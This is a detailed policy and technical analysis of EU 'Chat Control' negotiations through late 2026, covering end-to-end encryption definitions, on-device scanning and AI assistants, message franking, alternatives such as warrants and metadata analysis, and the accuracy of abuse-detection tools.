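By the narrower definition, a message is end-to-end encrypted if only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys, so that nobody can read it in transit. A message scanned before encryption still meets this definition, because the app encrypts it with the same keys.

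Under the broader definition, nobody except the sender and the recipients may learn anything about a message's content. As *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) explains, an outsider must not be able to find out which letter the message begins with, or whether it contains a particular word. The mathematical version of the definition allows outsiders to know the message's length, but they must not be able to work out any other property of the content noticeably better than by guessing.

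The narrower definition describes the encryption accurately, but it would cover an app that encrypted each message perfectly and then sent a readable copy to its maker. Few people would call such an app private. Knodel and colleagues point out that nothing in the encryption prevents this. Users have to trust that the company doesn't do it, and that experts who examine the app would notice if it did. The broader definition is therefore closer to what people expect when a company tells them that only they and their friends can read their messages.

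Knodel and colleagues agree with Levy and Robinson that no major app meets the strict standard. Many apps preview linked web pages, for example, which requires somebody outside the conversation to process the link. But Knodel and colleagues distinguish between small conveniences that users can turn off and features that expose conversations more widely. They sort apps into five categories, from strict end-to-end encryption to none, and put Signal and WhatsApp in the second. An app that adds an incompatible AI assistant drops to the third category if users can turn the assistant off completely, and to the last if they cannot turn it off at all. By the same rule, a compulsory scanner that reports what it finds would put an app in the last category.

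### What a single flag reveals

Suppose Anna's phone compares each photo she sends with a list, and sends the messaging company only a yes-or-no flag. An eavesdropper at the company knows that Anna has sent either a listed picture or a holiday photo of the same file size. If the photo is encrypted, the eavesdropper can only guess without the flag, and will be right half the time, but with an accurate flag they will be right every time. Cryptographers use a test much like this one to decide whether encryption is secure, and the system as a whole fails it even though nobody has broken the cipher.

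The company still learns little about most people from the flag. If one photo in a million matches, it could have predicted almost every "no". Information is measured in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. The average flag would carry about 0.00002 bits, so the company would need flags from some 47,000 photos to learn as much as from one coin toss. It learns far more from a "yes", which shows that Anna's account sent one of the listed pictures. The company normally also knows when and to whom.

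These figures depend on what is on the list. If somebody replaced the list with a picture of one page from a leaked memo, the flag would still be one word long, but it would identify everyone who had sent that page, possibly including the person who leaked it. If the company could test the same photo against 20 different lists, the combined results could single out one picture from about a million candidates (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

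Supporters are therefore right that scanning against a fixed list that contains only what it is claimed to contain would reveal very little about innocent people. But this protection depends on the list's contents and the limits on changing them, not on the small size of the flag. The table compares several designs under the two definitions.

| What the phone does | Unreadable on the way? | What anyone outside the conversation learns about the content |
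|---|---|---|
| Warns the user | Yes | Nothing |
| Blocks a picture and tells nobody else | Yes | Nothing |
| Sends noisy totals of warnings, as WhatsApp does | Yes | Almost nothing about any one person |
| Sends a yes-or-no flag | Yes | Whether the picture is on the list |
| Sends a matching picture to a moderator | Yes | The whole picture |
| Sends messages to an AI assistant on an ordinary server | Yes, between the users | Whatever the user or the app passes on |

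The objection to scanning people who are not under suspicion is weaker against blocking than opponents sometimes suggest. When a phone blocks listed pictures from being sent, the company learns nothing about the messages that are sent, except that they passed the check. People who object to blocking have to rely on other arguments, such as the owner's right to control the phone.

### Assistants that read private messages

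AI assistants raise the same question without police involvement. An assistant has to read a group chat to summarise it. In early 2025, WhatsApp users could already bring Meta's assistant into a chat by typing its name. The assistant could read only the messages that mentioned it or replied to it, but it processed them on servers, not on the phone.

Small models can run on a phone, but the most capable ones need more computing power. In principle, a server could process data while it stays encrypted, using fully homomorphic encryption. Knodel and colleagues cite an estimate by Zama, a company that develops this technique, that running an average-sized language model this way costs about $5,000 per word. A sealed server, like the one that adds up WhatsApp's warnings, is more practical. It is much better than an ordinary server, but its security depends on the hardware resisting attack, so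 Knodel and colleagues don't want companies to describe this processing as end-to-end encrypted.

They do consider processing on the phone fully compatible with end-to-end encryption, as long as companies do not use the messages to train models for other people. This supports the defenders of scam warnings and nudity filters, because a model that shows its results only to the phone's owner gives nobody else new information. WhatsApp's noisy totals are a small exception under the strict definition, which requires that a person's messages have no influence on what the company learns. Differential privacy only limits that influence.

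Abelson and colleagues object even to scanners that notify only the user. They consider what somebody could make a scanner reveal after an update, whereas Knodel and colleagues consider what a system reveals as it works today, so their positions conflict less directly than they seem to.

Assistants make that concern more serious. While a scanner with a list of known pictures can only check for matches, an assistant that understands its owner's messages, photos and notes can answer almost any question, including whether the owner has evaded tax or insulted a minister. Instead of commissioning a scanner, a government would only have to obtain the right to question the assistant. It could even argue that this protects privacy, because no officer would read anything unless the answer was yes. Keeping the model on the phone would not protect the owner's privacy if somebody else could question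 it.

### If the scanner never made a mistake

Many objections to scanning are about errors, so better software could weaken them. But some opponents would object even to a perfect scanner that found only illegal pictures and revealed nothing about the rest, like the contraband search Adler imagined.

Opponents argue mainly that the state should have grounds for suspecting somebody before it searches their private things. In the eighteenth century, British officers used general warrants to search houses without naming a suspect. People resented those searches even when the officers found what they were looking for. A universal scanner continually checks everyone, on devices they bought for their own use, so that the authorities can find a few offenders.

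The expense of surveillance also protects people, and making scanners more accurate would not replace that protection. A wiretap in the United States cost $119,000 on average in 2020, so investigators had to choose their targets carefully. Once a scanner is on every phone, searching one more person costs almost nothing. Abelson and colleagues value the expense because it discourages governments from searching widely. But it also leaves crimes unsolved, so victims of abuse have little reason to value it.

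A strict rule against checking people without suspicion would prohibit some familiar systems. Speed cameras check every passing car, and many photocopiers are built not to copy banknotes. Abelson and colleagues mention both as examples of machines that do only one job. The photocopier is quite close to a phone that blocks known abuse images, since it checks every page, whoever the user is, and stops the illegal copy. The important differences are how easily somebody could give the machine another job and how much of a person's life it could then observe. The objection to a perfect scanner is therefore strong if it can search a whole phone for anything, but much weaker if it can only block a fixed list of pictures.

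The December letter compares scanning to a camera in every living room that detects domestic disputes and sends the footage to the police. The comparison fits a classifier that sends suspicious family photos to a reviewer. It fits matching against a list of known images less well, because the camera would record mainly lawful behaviour, while an accurate match reveals a picture that is almost always illegal to possess.

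Even correct flags can burden people who need help more than a police investigation. Abelson and colleagues cite research finding that only 1% to 2% of child-welfare cases involve a child at imminent risk of serious harm. Most of the others require careful work by teachers, doctors or social workers. A scanner can correctly identify a nude picture of a 15-year-old but cannot determine whether she sent it to a boyfriend she trusts or to a blackmailer.

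### What people stop doing when they feel watched

Supporters want scanning to make offenders afraid of sending abuse images, but other people might avoid lawful conversations if they think somebody may be checking their messages. The scientists who signed the December letter expect this especially among teenagers, for whom they consider sexting a normal part of growing up.

The best evidence that scanning would deter people from legal activity comes from other kinds of surveillance. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency collected. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the revelations. The articles were legal to read, but visits dropped abruptly and a rising trend turned into a falling one.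 Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar effect on Google, where people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

A survey in Germany covered a situation closer to private messaging. In 2008, phone companies there had to store records of everyone's calls for six months, though not what people said. The polling firm Forsa surveyed about 1,000 people on whether this would affect them. Just over half said they would probably not use the phone or email to contact a marriage counsellor, psychotherapist or drug advice centre if they needed one. Opponents of the law had commissioned the survey, and people do not always act as they tell pollsters they would.

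These results make it likely that some people would censor themselves if the authorities introduced universal scanning, but they do not show how many. The surveillance Snowden revealed was secret, and nobody outside understood its limits, whereas a well-explained check for known abuse images might frighten few people who have none. Grooming detection and a nudity classifier that sends reports would probably have a larger effect. Grooming detection analyses ordinary words, so a teenager who wants to ask an adult about sex cannot know which sentence the software will flag.

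### Reports that users can prove

Opponents still need another way to find offenders on encrypted services. One option is to rely on recipients, who can read the messages and report them without weakening the encryption. But a company that cannot read the conversation needs to know that the recipient did not invent the message. Message franking, which Facebook introduced in 2016 for encrypted chats in Messenger, lets the company check this.

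Suppose a man called Carl threatens a girl called Ella. Slightly simplified, the method works like this:

1. Carl's app picks a random key and uses it to compute a short code from the message. The code reveals nothing to anyone without the key, and Carl cannot find another message and key that produce the same code.
2. The app encrypts the message and the key together for Ella. It sends this package to the company, along with the code.
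3. The company cannot open the package. It uses a secret key of its own to compute a stamp from the code, the two account names and the time, and then forwards everything to Ella.
4. Ella's app opens the package and computes the code again. If the result differs from the code that Carl sent, the app rejects the message.
5. If Ella reports the threat, her app sends the company the message, Carl's key, the code and the stamp. The company repeats both calculations. If they match, Carl's account sent Ella exactly those words.

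Ella cannot frame Carl, because she cannot make a valid stamp for a message he never sent. Carl cannot send Ella a message that she can read but not prove he sent, because her app would reject it. The company learns nothing about the content until Ella reports it. Only the company can check the stamp, so a leaked copy of the chat does not give outsiders the same proof.

The details of a system for reporting abuse in encrypted messages are easy to get wrong. In *Fast Message Franking* (2018), Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues showed a flaw in Facebook's method for reporting attachments. A sender could craft an encrypted file that opened as an abusive picture with one key and a harmless picture with another. The recipient saw the abusive picture, but a report sent Facebook the harmless one. Facebook fixed the flaw.

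Franking also proves only which account sent a message, not who was holding the phone. Its biggest limit is that somebody has to make a report. It can work well against blackmail, unwanted nude pictures and grooming that the child recognises. It does nothing when offenders trade pictures willingly or a child stays silent, the cases Levy and Robinson raised against relying on users' reports. The September 2025 signatories recommend education and hotlines with staff who understand trauma, which could encourage more children to come forward.

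### Metadata, undercover work and warrants

Metadata can also point to offenders. An adult's account that contacts dozens of unfamiliar teenagers in a week, most of whom block it, deserves attention whatever the messages contain. The company can limit how many strangers the account may contact, or ask a recipient whether something is wrong. These modest steps need less evidence than an arrest. For the police, a suspicious pattern alone is weak evidence, as Levy and Robinson argue. Two offenders who write only to each other may not produce a suspicious pattern.

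However, using metadata is hard to reconcile with the principle that people who are not under suspicion should not be scanned, because a company has to analyse everybody's contacts to find unusual accounts. A record of who someone messages can be as sensitive as the messages themselves, for example if it shows repeated contact with an abortion clinic. A service such as Signal, which deliberately keeps very little metadata, would have to start collecting more. Opponents of universal scanning can support such analysis for blocking spam and protecting users, but they cannot consistently treat it as harmless just because no one reads the messages.

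Undercover officers can look for offenders without searching the public's phones. They pose as children in places where groomers look for victims, or join groups that trade abuse images. Encryption does not stop them from reading a group's messages once they are members. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a large abuse site on the anonymity network Tor, and ran it for about two weeks. Under a single warrant, it sent visitors' computers software that revealed their internet addresses. The FBI later reported at least 350 arrests in the United States.

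The operation also had drawbacks. Visitors continued to download abuse images while the FBI ran the site, and one warrant led to searches of thousands of computers in many countries. Logging in to such a site is a good reason for suspicion, so the search was still much better targeted than a scanner on every phone. But undercover work takes trained officers a long time, and closed groups may require new members to supply new abuse images, which the police cannot do. Undercover work is least useful against an offender who abuses a child at home and shares the pictures with one trusted person.

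Once investigators have a suspect, a warrant can let them seize the suspect's phone and read the messages if they can unlock it. They can also install spying software on the phone remotely. Abelson and colleagues would accept court-approved scanning on a suspect's phone, as long as other phones do not carry the scanner. According to The Progressive Post, a 2021 study for the European Parliament's civil-liberties committee also recommended monitoring only people already under suspicion.

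Targeted hacking by police usually depends on a flaw that the phone's maker has not fixed. The police then have a reason to keep the flaw secret, which leaves other users at risk because criminals may find it too. Still, hacking a few suspects' phones subjects far fewer people to a search than scanning every phone.

A warrant also requires a lead, and end-to-end encryption removes the leads that companies now find by scanning messages on their servers. Victims' reports, metadata, undercover work and the phones of arrested offenders could replace some of these leads, but are least likely to replace those about careful offenders whose victims stay silent. The European Parliament's plan to search only suspects would leave the same gap.

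## What EU governments and the European Parliament each want

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse, which opponents call "Chat Control". It can take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, in which the governments of the 27 member states vote, accept the same text. The Parliament wants judges to order searches of particular suspects, while the Council wants companies to be free to search all their users. Both have rejected compulsory scanning of encrypted messages, but a leaked text from late November 2026 has raised the question of whether companies could scan them by choice.

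### Why the 2022 proposal led to scanning on phones

The Commission's main tool was the detection order. It applied to a service, so the company running it would also have searched the messages of people nobody suspected.

An email company without end-to-end encryption could have run this search on its own servers, but WhatsApp would have had to remove its encryption or build a scanner into its app. The proposal would therefore have forced any company that wanted to keep its encryption to scan on users' devices. An order covering grooming would also have required the app to analyse the text of conversations.

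The Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position* (2025) describes earlier versions of the law in the same way. The coalition, whose steering committee includes the Internet Society and Mozilla, campaigned against those versions.

### How the Parliament and the Council changed the proposal

The Parliament settled its position in November 2023. The Council of the EU (2026) compared it with the governments' position in a paper for talks in April. Under the Parliament's position, only a judicial authority can issue a detection order, which can cover known and new child sexual abuse material but not grooming. The order must be limited to individual users or a specific group, with "reasonable grounds of suspicion" that they have a link to such material, "even an indirect one". It must also be necessary and proportionate, and the company's own measures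 against abuse must have proved insufficient. End-to-end encrypted messages are exempt.

A group can include the subscribers to a particular channel. Suppose police arrest a man who traded abuse images in an unencrypted channel with 40 members. A judge could probably order the service to search the messages of all 40, even if the police had no evidence against most of them individually. Paulic's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse* describes the targets as users already known for such offences, but the Parliament's wording is broader.

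The governments took two more years to agree. By September 2025 they were discussing a draft that limited compulsory scanning to images and web links. It would have exempted written conversations but still involved detection on the phone. In early November Denmark, which then held the Council's six-month rotating presidency, proposed making the scanning voluntary, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control* (2025). The governments agreed on 26 November.

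The EU governments' mandate deleted detection orders. It would permanently allow companies to search private messages for known and new child sexual abuse material and for grooming. Under the mandate, the regulation must not "prohibit, make impossible, weaken, circumvent or otherwise undermine" encryption, or oblige a company to decrypt messages. Three years after the law takes effect, the Commission would have to assess how accurate the technology is and whether compulsory detection has become necessary and feasible.

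The Parliament's version kept mandatory searches but limited them to suspects, while the Council's made searches voluntary and let companies continue searching everyone. Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for home affairs, told a parliamentary committee in December that he was disappointed by the Council's version and preferred the Parliament's, Paulic reports. His preference is understandable because only the Parliament's version could force an unwilling company to search.

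Another part of the law affects how voluntary the Council's scanning would be. According to the Global Encryption Coalition, a company that finds a risk of abuse on its service would have to take "all reasonable mitigation measures", and the governments count voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages among them. A regulator might then ask a company why it had chosen not to scan. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress note from the presidency dated 22 June, records a provisional agreement that reduces the pressure to scan. Companies would have to act on the risk but could in principle choose how.

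The planned law covers only services that do not depend on the telephone numbering system, such as internet messaging and email. It excludes traditional phone calls and SMS, though the Commission would later consider including them. After talks in May, the Council of the EU noted that negotiators had not agreed whether to exempt audio as well, and the question was still open in late June.

### The temporary permission that lapsed and came back

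While the permanent law is under negotiation, a temporary one determines what companies may do. In December 2020, EU rules on the confidentiality of communications began to apply to internet messaging and email. This left companies without permission to search private messages for abuse, which some had been doing for years. In 2021 the EU adopted an interim regulation that made an exception for these searches, and it later extended the exception to 3 April 2026.

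The Commission proposed extending the exception by two years, and the governments agreed. In March 2026 the Parliament voted to extend it only in a much narrower form. Two rounds of talks failed within a week. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*, a spokesperson for the Cypriot Council presidency said most governments thought the Parliament's changes would have made the measure "ineffective". The Parliament rejected the extension on 26 March, and the exception lapsed on 3 April.

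Meister reported in June that some large companies carried on scanning without it. Breyer, who opposes the scanning, points out that the lapse did not affect court-ordered wiretaps, user reports, or searches of public posts and cloud storage. The presidency still considered the gap a danger to children and looked for a way to close it.

In the June note, it suggested that the governments adopt the old rules again as a new regulation and send them to the Parliament for a second reading. It admitted that doing this after the Parliament had rejected the proposal would be "without precedent in the present circumstances". A second reading would favour the governments because the Parliament can then reject or change the Council's text only with an absolute majority of all its members, which means 361 of 720, so members who stay away in effect help the Council.

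In July, on the last day before its summer break, the Parliament voted on an amendment to limit scanning to suspects identified by the judiciary. According to Breyer, in *EU governments adopt return of Chat Control 1.0*, 322 members voted for the amendment and 255 against, but it failed because it was 39 votes short of an absolute majority. Breyer adds that most of the members who voted also opposed the regulation as a whole, so he says it became law without the Parliament's approval. *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, says that the Parliament approved the regulation. The procedure was lawful, but it allowed the regulation to pass without a simple majority in the chamber.

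The governments then adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining. It applies until 3 April 2028, or until a permanent law replaces it. The regulation allows companies to search private messages for abuse images and analyse text for signs of grooming. Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle* (2026) names Outlook, Gmail and Instagram as examples of the services concerned. The regulation exempts audio and end-to-end encrypted messages.

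Breyer called the exemption for encrypted messages symbolic, since companies do not scan them anyway, but Ireland and France still criticised it. Ireland had taken over the Council presidency at the start of July and would write the compromise texts for the rest of the year.

### The dispute over private messages

Tar (2026) reported in *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* that by the end of June the negotiators had agreed on almost everything except detection. Nobody was still asking for the detection orders the Commission had originally proposed. The Council of the EU pointed out in a second note of 22 June that neither side's mandate included generalised detection orders.

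EU governments and the European Parliament largely agree on public content. Both would let the EU Centre, a planned agency against child sexual abuse, search public websites and social media on its own initiative. They disagree about private, unencrypted messages and files.

The presidency has tried to combine the two models. Its proposal in May would have let companies choose to search private content after notifying the EU Centre. National authorities could have stopped these searches or ordered searches of specific users. The presidency wanted to avoid calling these users "suspects" so that the regulation would not interfere with criminal law, but the Parliament's safeguard depends on that word.

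In September the Irish presidency added "search plans". Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reports that a company would apparently have to describe which technology it uses and how it prevents mistakes, though even the German negotiators were unsure what the term meant. The plans could target "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, individual users. One such part could presumably be all pictures in Instagram's private messages, and searching those would still cover millions of people under no suspicion.

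The governments also insisted that companies must find at least as much abuse material as they do under the temporary rules. This is hard to reconcile with the Parliament's position that searches should be limited to suspects, because such searches will miss offenders whom nobody suspected.

After these talks, the presidency acknowledged that it had no mandate to accept the Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a Swedish campaigner's summary of the Council's report, explains that some governments opposed orders against specific users, while others opposed any order that led to indiscriminate scanning.

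The best account of their positions in November is a leaked cable that Germany's diplomats in Brussels sent on the 18th. The French outlet Contexte revealed it, the German news site netzpolitik.org published it, and *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* summarises it in English. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known material, new material and grooming. Several others supported searches for known and new material, and some wanted searches for known material only. France and Hungary called the inclusion of grooming a red line.

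The table draws on the leaked cable, the Council's published notes and reports on the talks. Its last row also uses the Irish presidency's leaked text of 27 November, as Reuter describes it.

| Question about private content | European Parliament | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| What may companies search for? | Known material only | At least nine want known material, new material and grooming; others want less |
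| Whose messages? | Those of specific users under suspicion | Everyone's; some governments might accept limits to parts of a service or, where possible, to individual users |
| Who decides? | A judge, in advance | The company; the May proposal would have let a national authority stop a search |
| Must the company search? | Yes, if it receives an order | No, under the 2025 mandate; the leaked Irish compromise may add orders to voluntary scanning |
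| What about end-to-end encrypted messages? | Exempt, as a condition for discussing detection at all | Exempt under the 2025 mandate; the leaked Irish text drops the explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning |

The Parliament's limit to known material is stricter than its 2023 position, which would have allowed orders for new material too. But it has moved closer to the governments on voluntary searches. According to a Council record from July, it could accept them alongside orders, as long as they target specific people and include safeguards.

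### The arguments in the negotiating room

The governments doubt that targeted orders would be much practical use. If the police already suspect somebody, they can obtain that person's data from the company and analyse it themselves, according to Meister's leaked minutes from the spring. This objection is serious, because a detection order would mostly add a continuing search by the company to the powers investigators already have. It would be most useful for groups, where investigators know of a channel but not which of its members are trading abuse images.

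In the November cable, Spain's representative supported broad scanning by noting that Spanish civil-society organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. If those videos were public, they are weak evidence for scanning private messages, because both sides already agree on searching public content. The Commission's representative argued, more relevantly, that legal uncertainty was keeping some companies from searching on a large scale across the EU. A permanent law would remove that uncertainty even if it allowed only targeted searches.

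The Parliament's negotiators mainly argue that courts would strike down any law that permits mass surveillance. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate Party member who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl for *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that any such text was unlawful and would not survive in court. The Council's own lawyers have raised similar doubts.

Neither the governments nor the Parliament is united. In June Italy, Poland and Austria criticised any scanning by companies, while France said it had no room to negotiate on a broad scope. Germany's government publicly ruled out suspicionless scanning in 2025, but the campaign group Chatkontrolle Stoppen says the German interior ministry now supports voluntary suspicionless scanning in Brussels. On 1 December the group asked the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, to ensure Germany votes against it.

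The Parliament's lead negotiator, the Spanish conservative Javier Zarzalejos, had reached compromises with the presidency, according to the leaked cable. The negotiators for the other political groups would not support them. The presidency therefore considered bypassing these negotiators and bringing in the groups' leaders. Gregorová said the plan worried her. Ireland denied having contacted the leaders, according to Contexte.

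### Could dropping one clause bring back on-device scanning?

Meister reported in June that the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the regulation, which would probably also rule out on-device scanning. But the Council's note ten days later lists encrypted communications as within the regulation's scope, while adding that the regulation does not weaken security measures or oblige companies to decrypt messages or create access to them.

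The two accounts are compatible if the law as a whole is considered separately from its rules on detection. For example, an encrypted messaging app might have to assess the risk of abuse on its service without having to search any messages. But a rule against forcing a company to scan encrypted messages is weaker than a ban on scanning them, because it would not stop the company from choosing to do so.

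This difference prompted the warning from the German Bar Association (DAV), which Reuter reported on 2 December. The DAV says the leaked Irish text would remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted communication from the rules on voluntary scanning. It thinks this could allow companies to check messages on the phone before encrypting them.

EU law normally prohibits companies from monitoring private communications, and the temporary regulation makes an exception. Because that exception leaves out encrypted messages, the normal prohibition still protects them. If the permanent law kept the exception but dropped the exclusion, a company could argue that the exception now covered encrypted messages too. If a messaging company then added a scanner to its app and reported matches with a list of known images, a ban on compulsory decryption would not help its users, because no authority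 would have ordered the scanning.

Reuter's article contains no reply from the governments. Their best answer would be the clause in their 2025 mandate that prohibits the regulation from weakening or circumventing encryption. If the final law keeps that clause, a court might conclude that the law cannot permit a scanner that gets around encryption. But such a scanner leaves encryption intact under the narrower definition of end-to-end encryption, and the clause does not specify which definition applies. Explicitly excluding such scanners would avoid the problem.

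Statements from individual governments give the lawyers some reason for concern. Ireland and France criticised the exclusion in July, and in the November cable France's representative described giving up the scanning of encrypted content as a concession to the Parliament. A government that sees the exclusion as a concession may want something in return, or may withdraw it if the talks go badly.

The leaked text would not by itself put a scanner on anyone's phone. A company would have to want one, and Apple abandoned its plan even though it had designed the system. Breyer calls the exclusion symbolic, which is accurate as long as no company wants to scan encrypted messages. The exclusion would matter if a company changed its mind, or if a regulator began to treat on-device scanning as a reasonable way to reduce risk.

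The DAV also objects to the rest of the compromise. Its president, Stefan von Raumer, argues that mass surveillance remains incompatible with the rule of law even when companies do it voluntarily. The association wants searches to require concrete suspicion and a judge's order, and to be limited to identified suspects and known material. It also wants protection for lawyers' communications with their clients. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft calls the Irish proposal "ridiculous". He says the negotiators were supposed to choose between mass surveillance and targeted measures, and that combining the two is not a compromise.

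### The meetings of 2 and 8 December

The Irish presidency needed new instructions from the governments before it could offer the Parliament a deal, and the governments' ambassadors met in Brussels on 2 December to discuss them. The day before, Breyer had predicted in a headline that they would "greenlight" a mandate for mass scanning. Reuter confirmed on the evening of 2 December that they had met but did not report a decision, so it is unclear whether the governments support the Irish text, including its change on encryption.

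The next talks with the Parliament are on 8 December. The presidency hopes to conclude the negotiations then and, according to the leaked cable, believes the Parliament also wants to finish by that date. Reuter considered a deal far from certain.

If the talks fail, the temporary regulation remains in force until April 2028. Companies could continue to search unencrypted messages, and encrypted ones would keep their explicit exemption. In June the presidency warned the governments that reviving the temporary rules might make a permanent compromise harder to reach. Breyer goes further, arguing that governments have no reason to accept the Parliament's system while they can keep renewing the existing one. The Parliament also has a reason to wait, because the temporary regulation would protect encrypted messages more clearly than the leaked Irish text.

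## Does scanning find offenders, and how often does it flag the innocent?

A scanner flags more innocent people if companies search everybody's messages, as EU governments want, than if they search only those of suspects, as the Parliament wants. Even a very accurate scanner makes many mistakes when almost everything it checks is innocent.

Precision, the share of flagged items that are what the scanner takes them for, depends on three numbers. The base rate *b* is the share of all items that are illegal. The detection rate *d* is the share of illegal items that the scanner flags, and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of innocent items that it flags. Then:

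precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose people send a billion pictures a day through a messaging service, 1,000 of them are illegal, and the scanner flags 90% of those, or 900 a day. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about a million lawful, private pictures a day, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. Reviewing each flagged picture for 30 seconds would take about 1,000 moderators working eight hours a day.

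| False-positive rate | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| One in a million | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| One in 50 billion | 900 | one every 50 days | over 99.99% |

The assumed base rate of one in a million is realistic. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), its second evaluation of voluntary scanning, gives figures from two companies. Microsoft checked 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as child sexual abuse material, or 2.7 per million. LinkedIn found two illegal images among about 25 million images and videos from the EU, or 0.08 per million. Both figures exclude material the detectors missed, so the true rates are higher.

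Searching fewer people can improve precision without better software. In a channel where one picture in 100 is illegal, about 90% of the pictures flagged by a scanner with the same 0.1% false-positive rate would be illegal. This is a practical argument for the Parliament's position, although a search limited to that channel would miss illegal pictures sent elsewhere.

A company can also run a second detector on whatever the first one flags. If each wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent pictures and their errors are independent, both will flag only one innocent picture in a million. But two detectors trained on similar pictures will often make the same mistake, such as flagging a photo of a toddler in the bath. Apple's threshold of 30 matches depended on a similar assumption of independence.

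### Known images

Matching against a list is by far the most accurate method. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop PhotoDNA, told the US Congress in 2019 that it makes one false match in 50 billion. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, points out that independent researchers can't access the real list and have to test with substitute pictures. She adds that nobody has published the method behind another popular figure, one error in a trillion.

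Google has supplied the best figures from real traffic. In 2023 its hash matching flagged 1,576 items on services covered by the EU's temporary rules, and human reviewers rejected 18 of them. In 2024 they rejected 10 of 1,834. Precision was about 98.9% in 2023 and 99.5% in 2024.

Google's error ratio of about 1% is compatible with the PhotoDNA figure because Google divides its mistakes by the number of flags rather than the number of innocent items it checked. It did not tell the Commission how many innocent items it checked, but if it was a billion, 18 mistakes would mean a false-positive rate of about one in 56 million. Some of the 18 may have been correct matches to entries that should never have been on the list.

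These figures do not show how many listed images the scans miss. Offenders can alter a picture so that it no longer matches. In 2022 Shubham Jain, Ana-Maria Crețu and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye tested this on several perceptual hashes, using ordinary photos in place of illegal ones. They could alter more than 99.9% of the photos to avoid a match while keeping the content recognisable. Most offenders probably don't alter their pictures, but software that does it for them would be easy to share.

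A list of known material is also little use on some services. Yubo, a French social app popular with teenagers, suspended 7,720 EU accounts for child sexual abuse in 2023. Only two were suspended for sharing known material, while 938 were suspended for sharing new material and 6,780 for soliciting or sexually exploiting a child.

### New images

The best published figure for new material comes from Thorn, an American organisation that supplies detection software. Thorn says its classifier can reach a precision of 99%, which the European Commission equates with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But precision is the share of flagged pictures that are illegal, while the false-positive rate is the share of legal pictures that are flagged. If the classifier finds 90% of illegal pictures, both figures can be true only when about a tenth of the pictures in the test are illegal. In the messaging example,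 where one picture in a million is illegal, the same classifier would have a precision of 0.09%.

Classifiers did worse in internal research by ZAC NRW, the central cybercrime unit of prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. According to Wilde, the research found false-positive rates of 5% to 7% for classifiers that sort material police have already seized. One classifier flagged pictures of flowers. At those rates, scanning a billion innocent pictures a day would produce 50 to 70 million false flags daily. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers set these classifiers to miss as little as possible, and nobody is proposing to use them on private messages. But any classifier involves the same trade-off between false flags and missed abuse.

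Wilde also argues that nobody can establish in advance how accurately a detector will identify new material. Testers can check its results against confirmed answers only for known images, and offenders change what they do to avoid detection. She therefore thinks the law should treat detection of new material separately from detection of known images.

Her argument is too strong about false flags, because a company can have people check the flagged pictures in a trial and calculate the precision. She is largely right about missed pictures. If one picture in a million is illegal and the classifier finds 90% of them, about one unflagged picture in ten million is illegal. Reviewers would have to check roughly 100 million private pictures to find ten that the classifier missed. Researchers can instead test the classifier on confirmed images kept out of its training, but the result holds only if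 future material resembles past material. AI-generated images make that less certain. NCMEC received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.

Supporters have good reason to want detection of unknown abuse material despite its errors. A new picture is more likely than a known one to show a child who is still being abused. ECLAG's *Briefing note on the proposed CSAR* (2025), from a coalition of child-rights groups, also argues that lists of known material exist only because somebody can first find unknown material. That overstates the dependence, since analysts also add pictures that police find on seized devices and that the public sends to hotlines.

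### Grooming

For grooming, Yubo's figures are the most useful because they come from real conversations. Its moderators took no action in 20% of the cases its software flagged in 2023 and 13% in 2024. Yubo calls the 2024 result 87% accuracy, but it is precision, the share of flags that Yubo's own moderators judged correct, and does not show how many groomers the software missed.

The software's flags would probably be right less often elsewhere. Yubo introduces young people to strangers, so grooming is likely to be more common there than in chats between relatives or colleagues.

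The Commission also cites a 2025 review of academic studies, which found that machine learning can reach 92% accuracy in detecting grooming. Accuracy here means the share of all conversations, harmful and harmless, that are classified correctly. If a detector got 92% of each kind right and one conversation in 100,000 involved grooming, then out of ten million conversations it would flag 92 of the 100 grooming cases and about 800,000 harmless ones. Many studies in this field rely on chat logs in which adult volunteers posed as children, and real children may write differently.

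| Detector | Best published figure | Who measured it | Did the test resemble real traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, known images | At most one false match in 50 billion | Private tests, cited by a developer of the tool | Outsiders cannot check |
| Google hash matching, known images | 99.5% of flags correct in 2024 | Google's reviewers | Yes |
| Thorn classifier, known and new images | 99% precision, or 0.1% false positives | Thorn | Almost certainly not |
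| ZAC NRW research classifiers | 5–7% false positives | ZAC NRW | No, seized material |
| Yubo, grooming | 87% of flags confirmed in 2024 | Yubo's moderators | Yes, on one app for young people |
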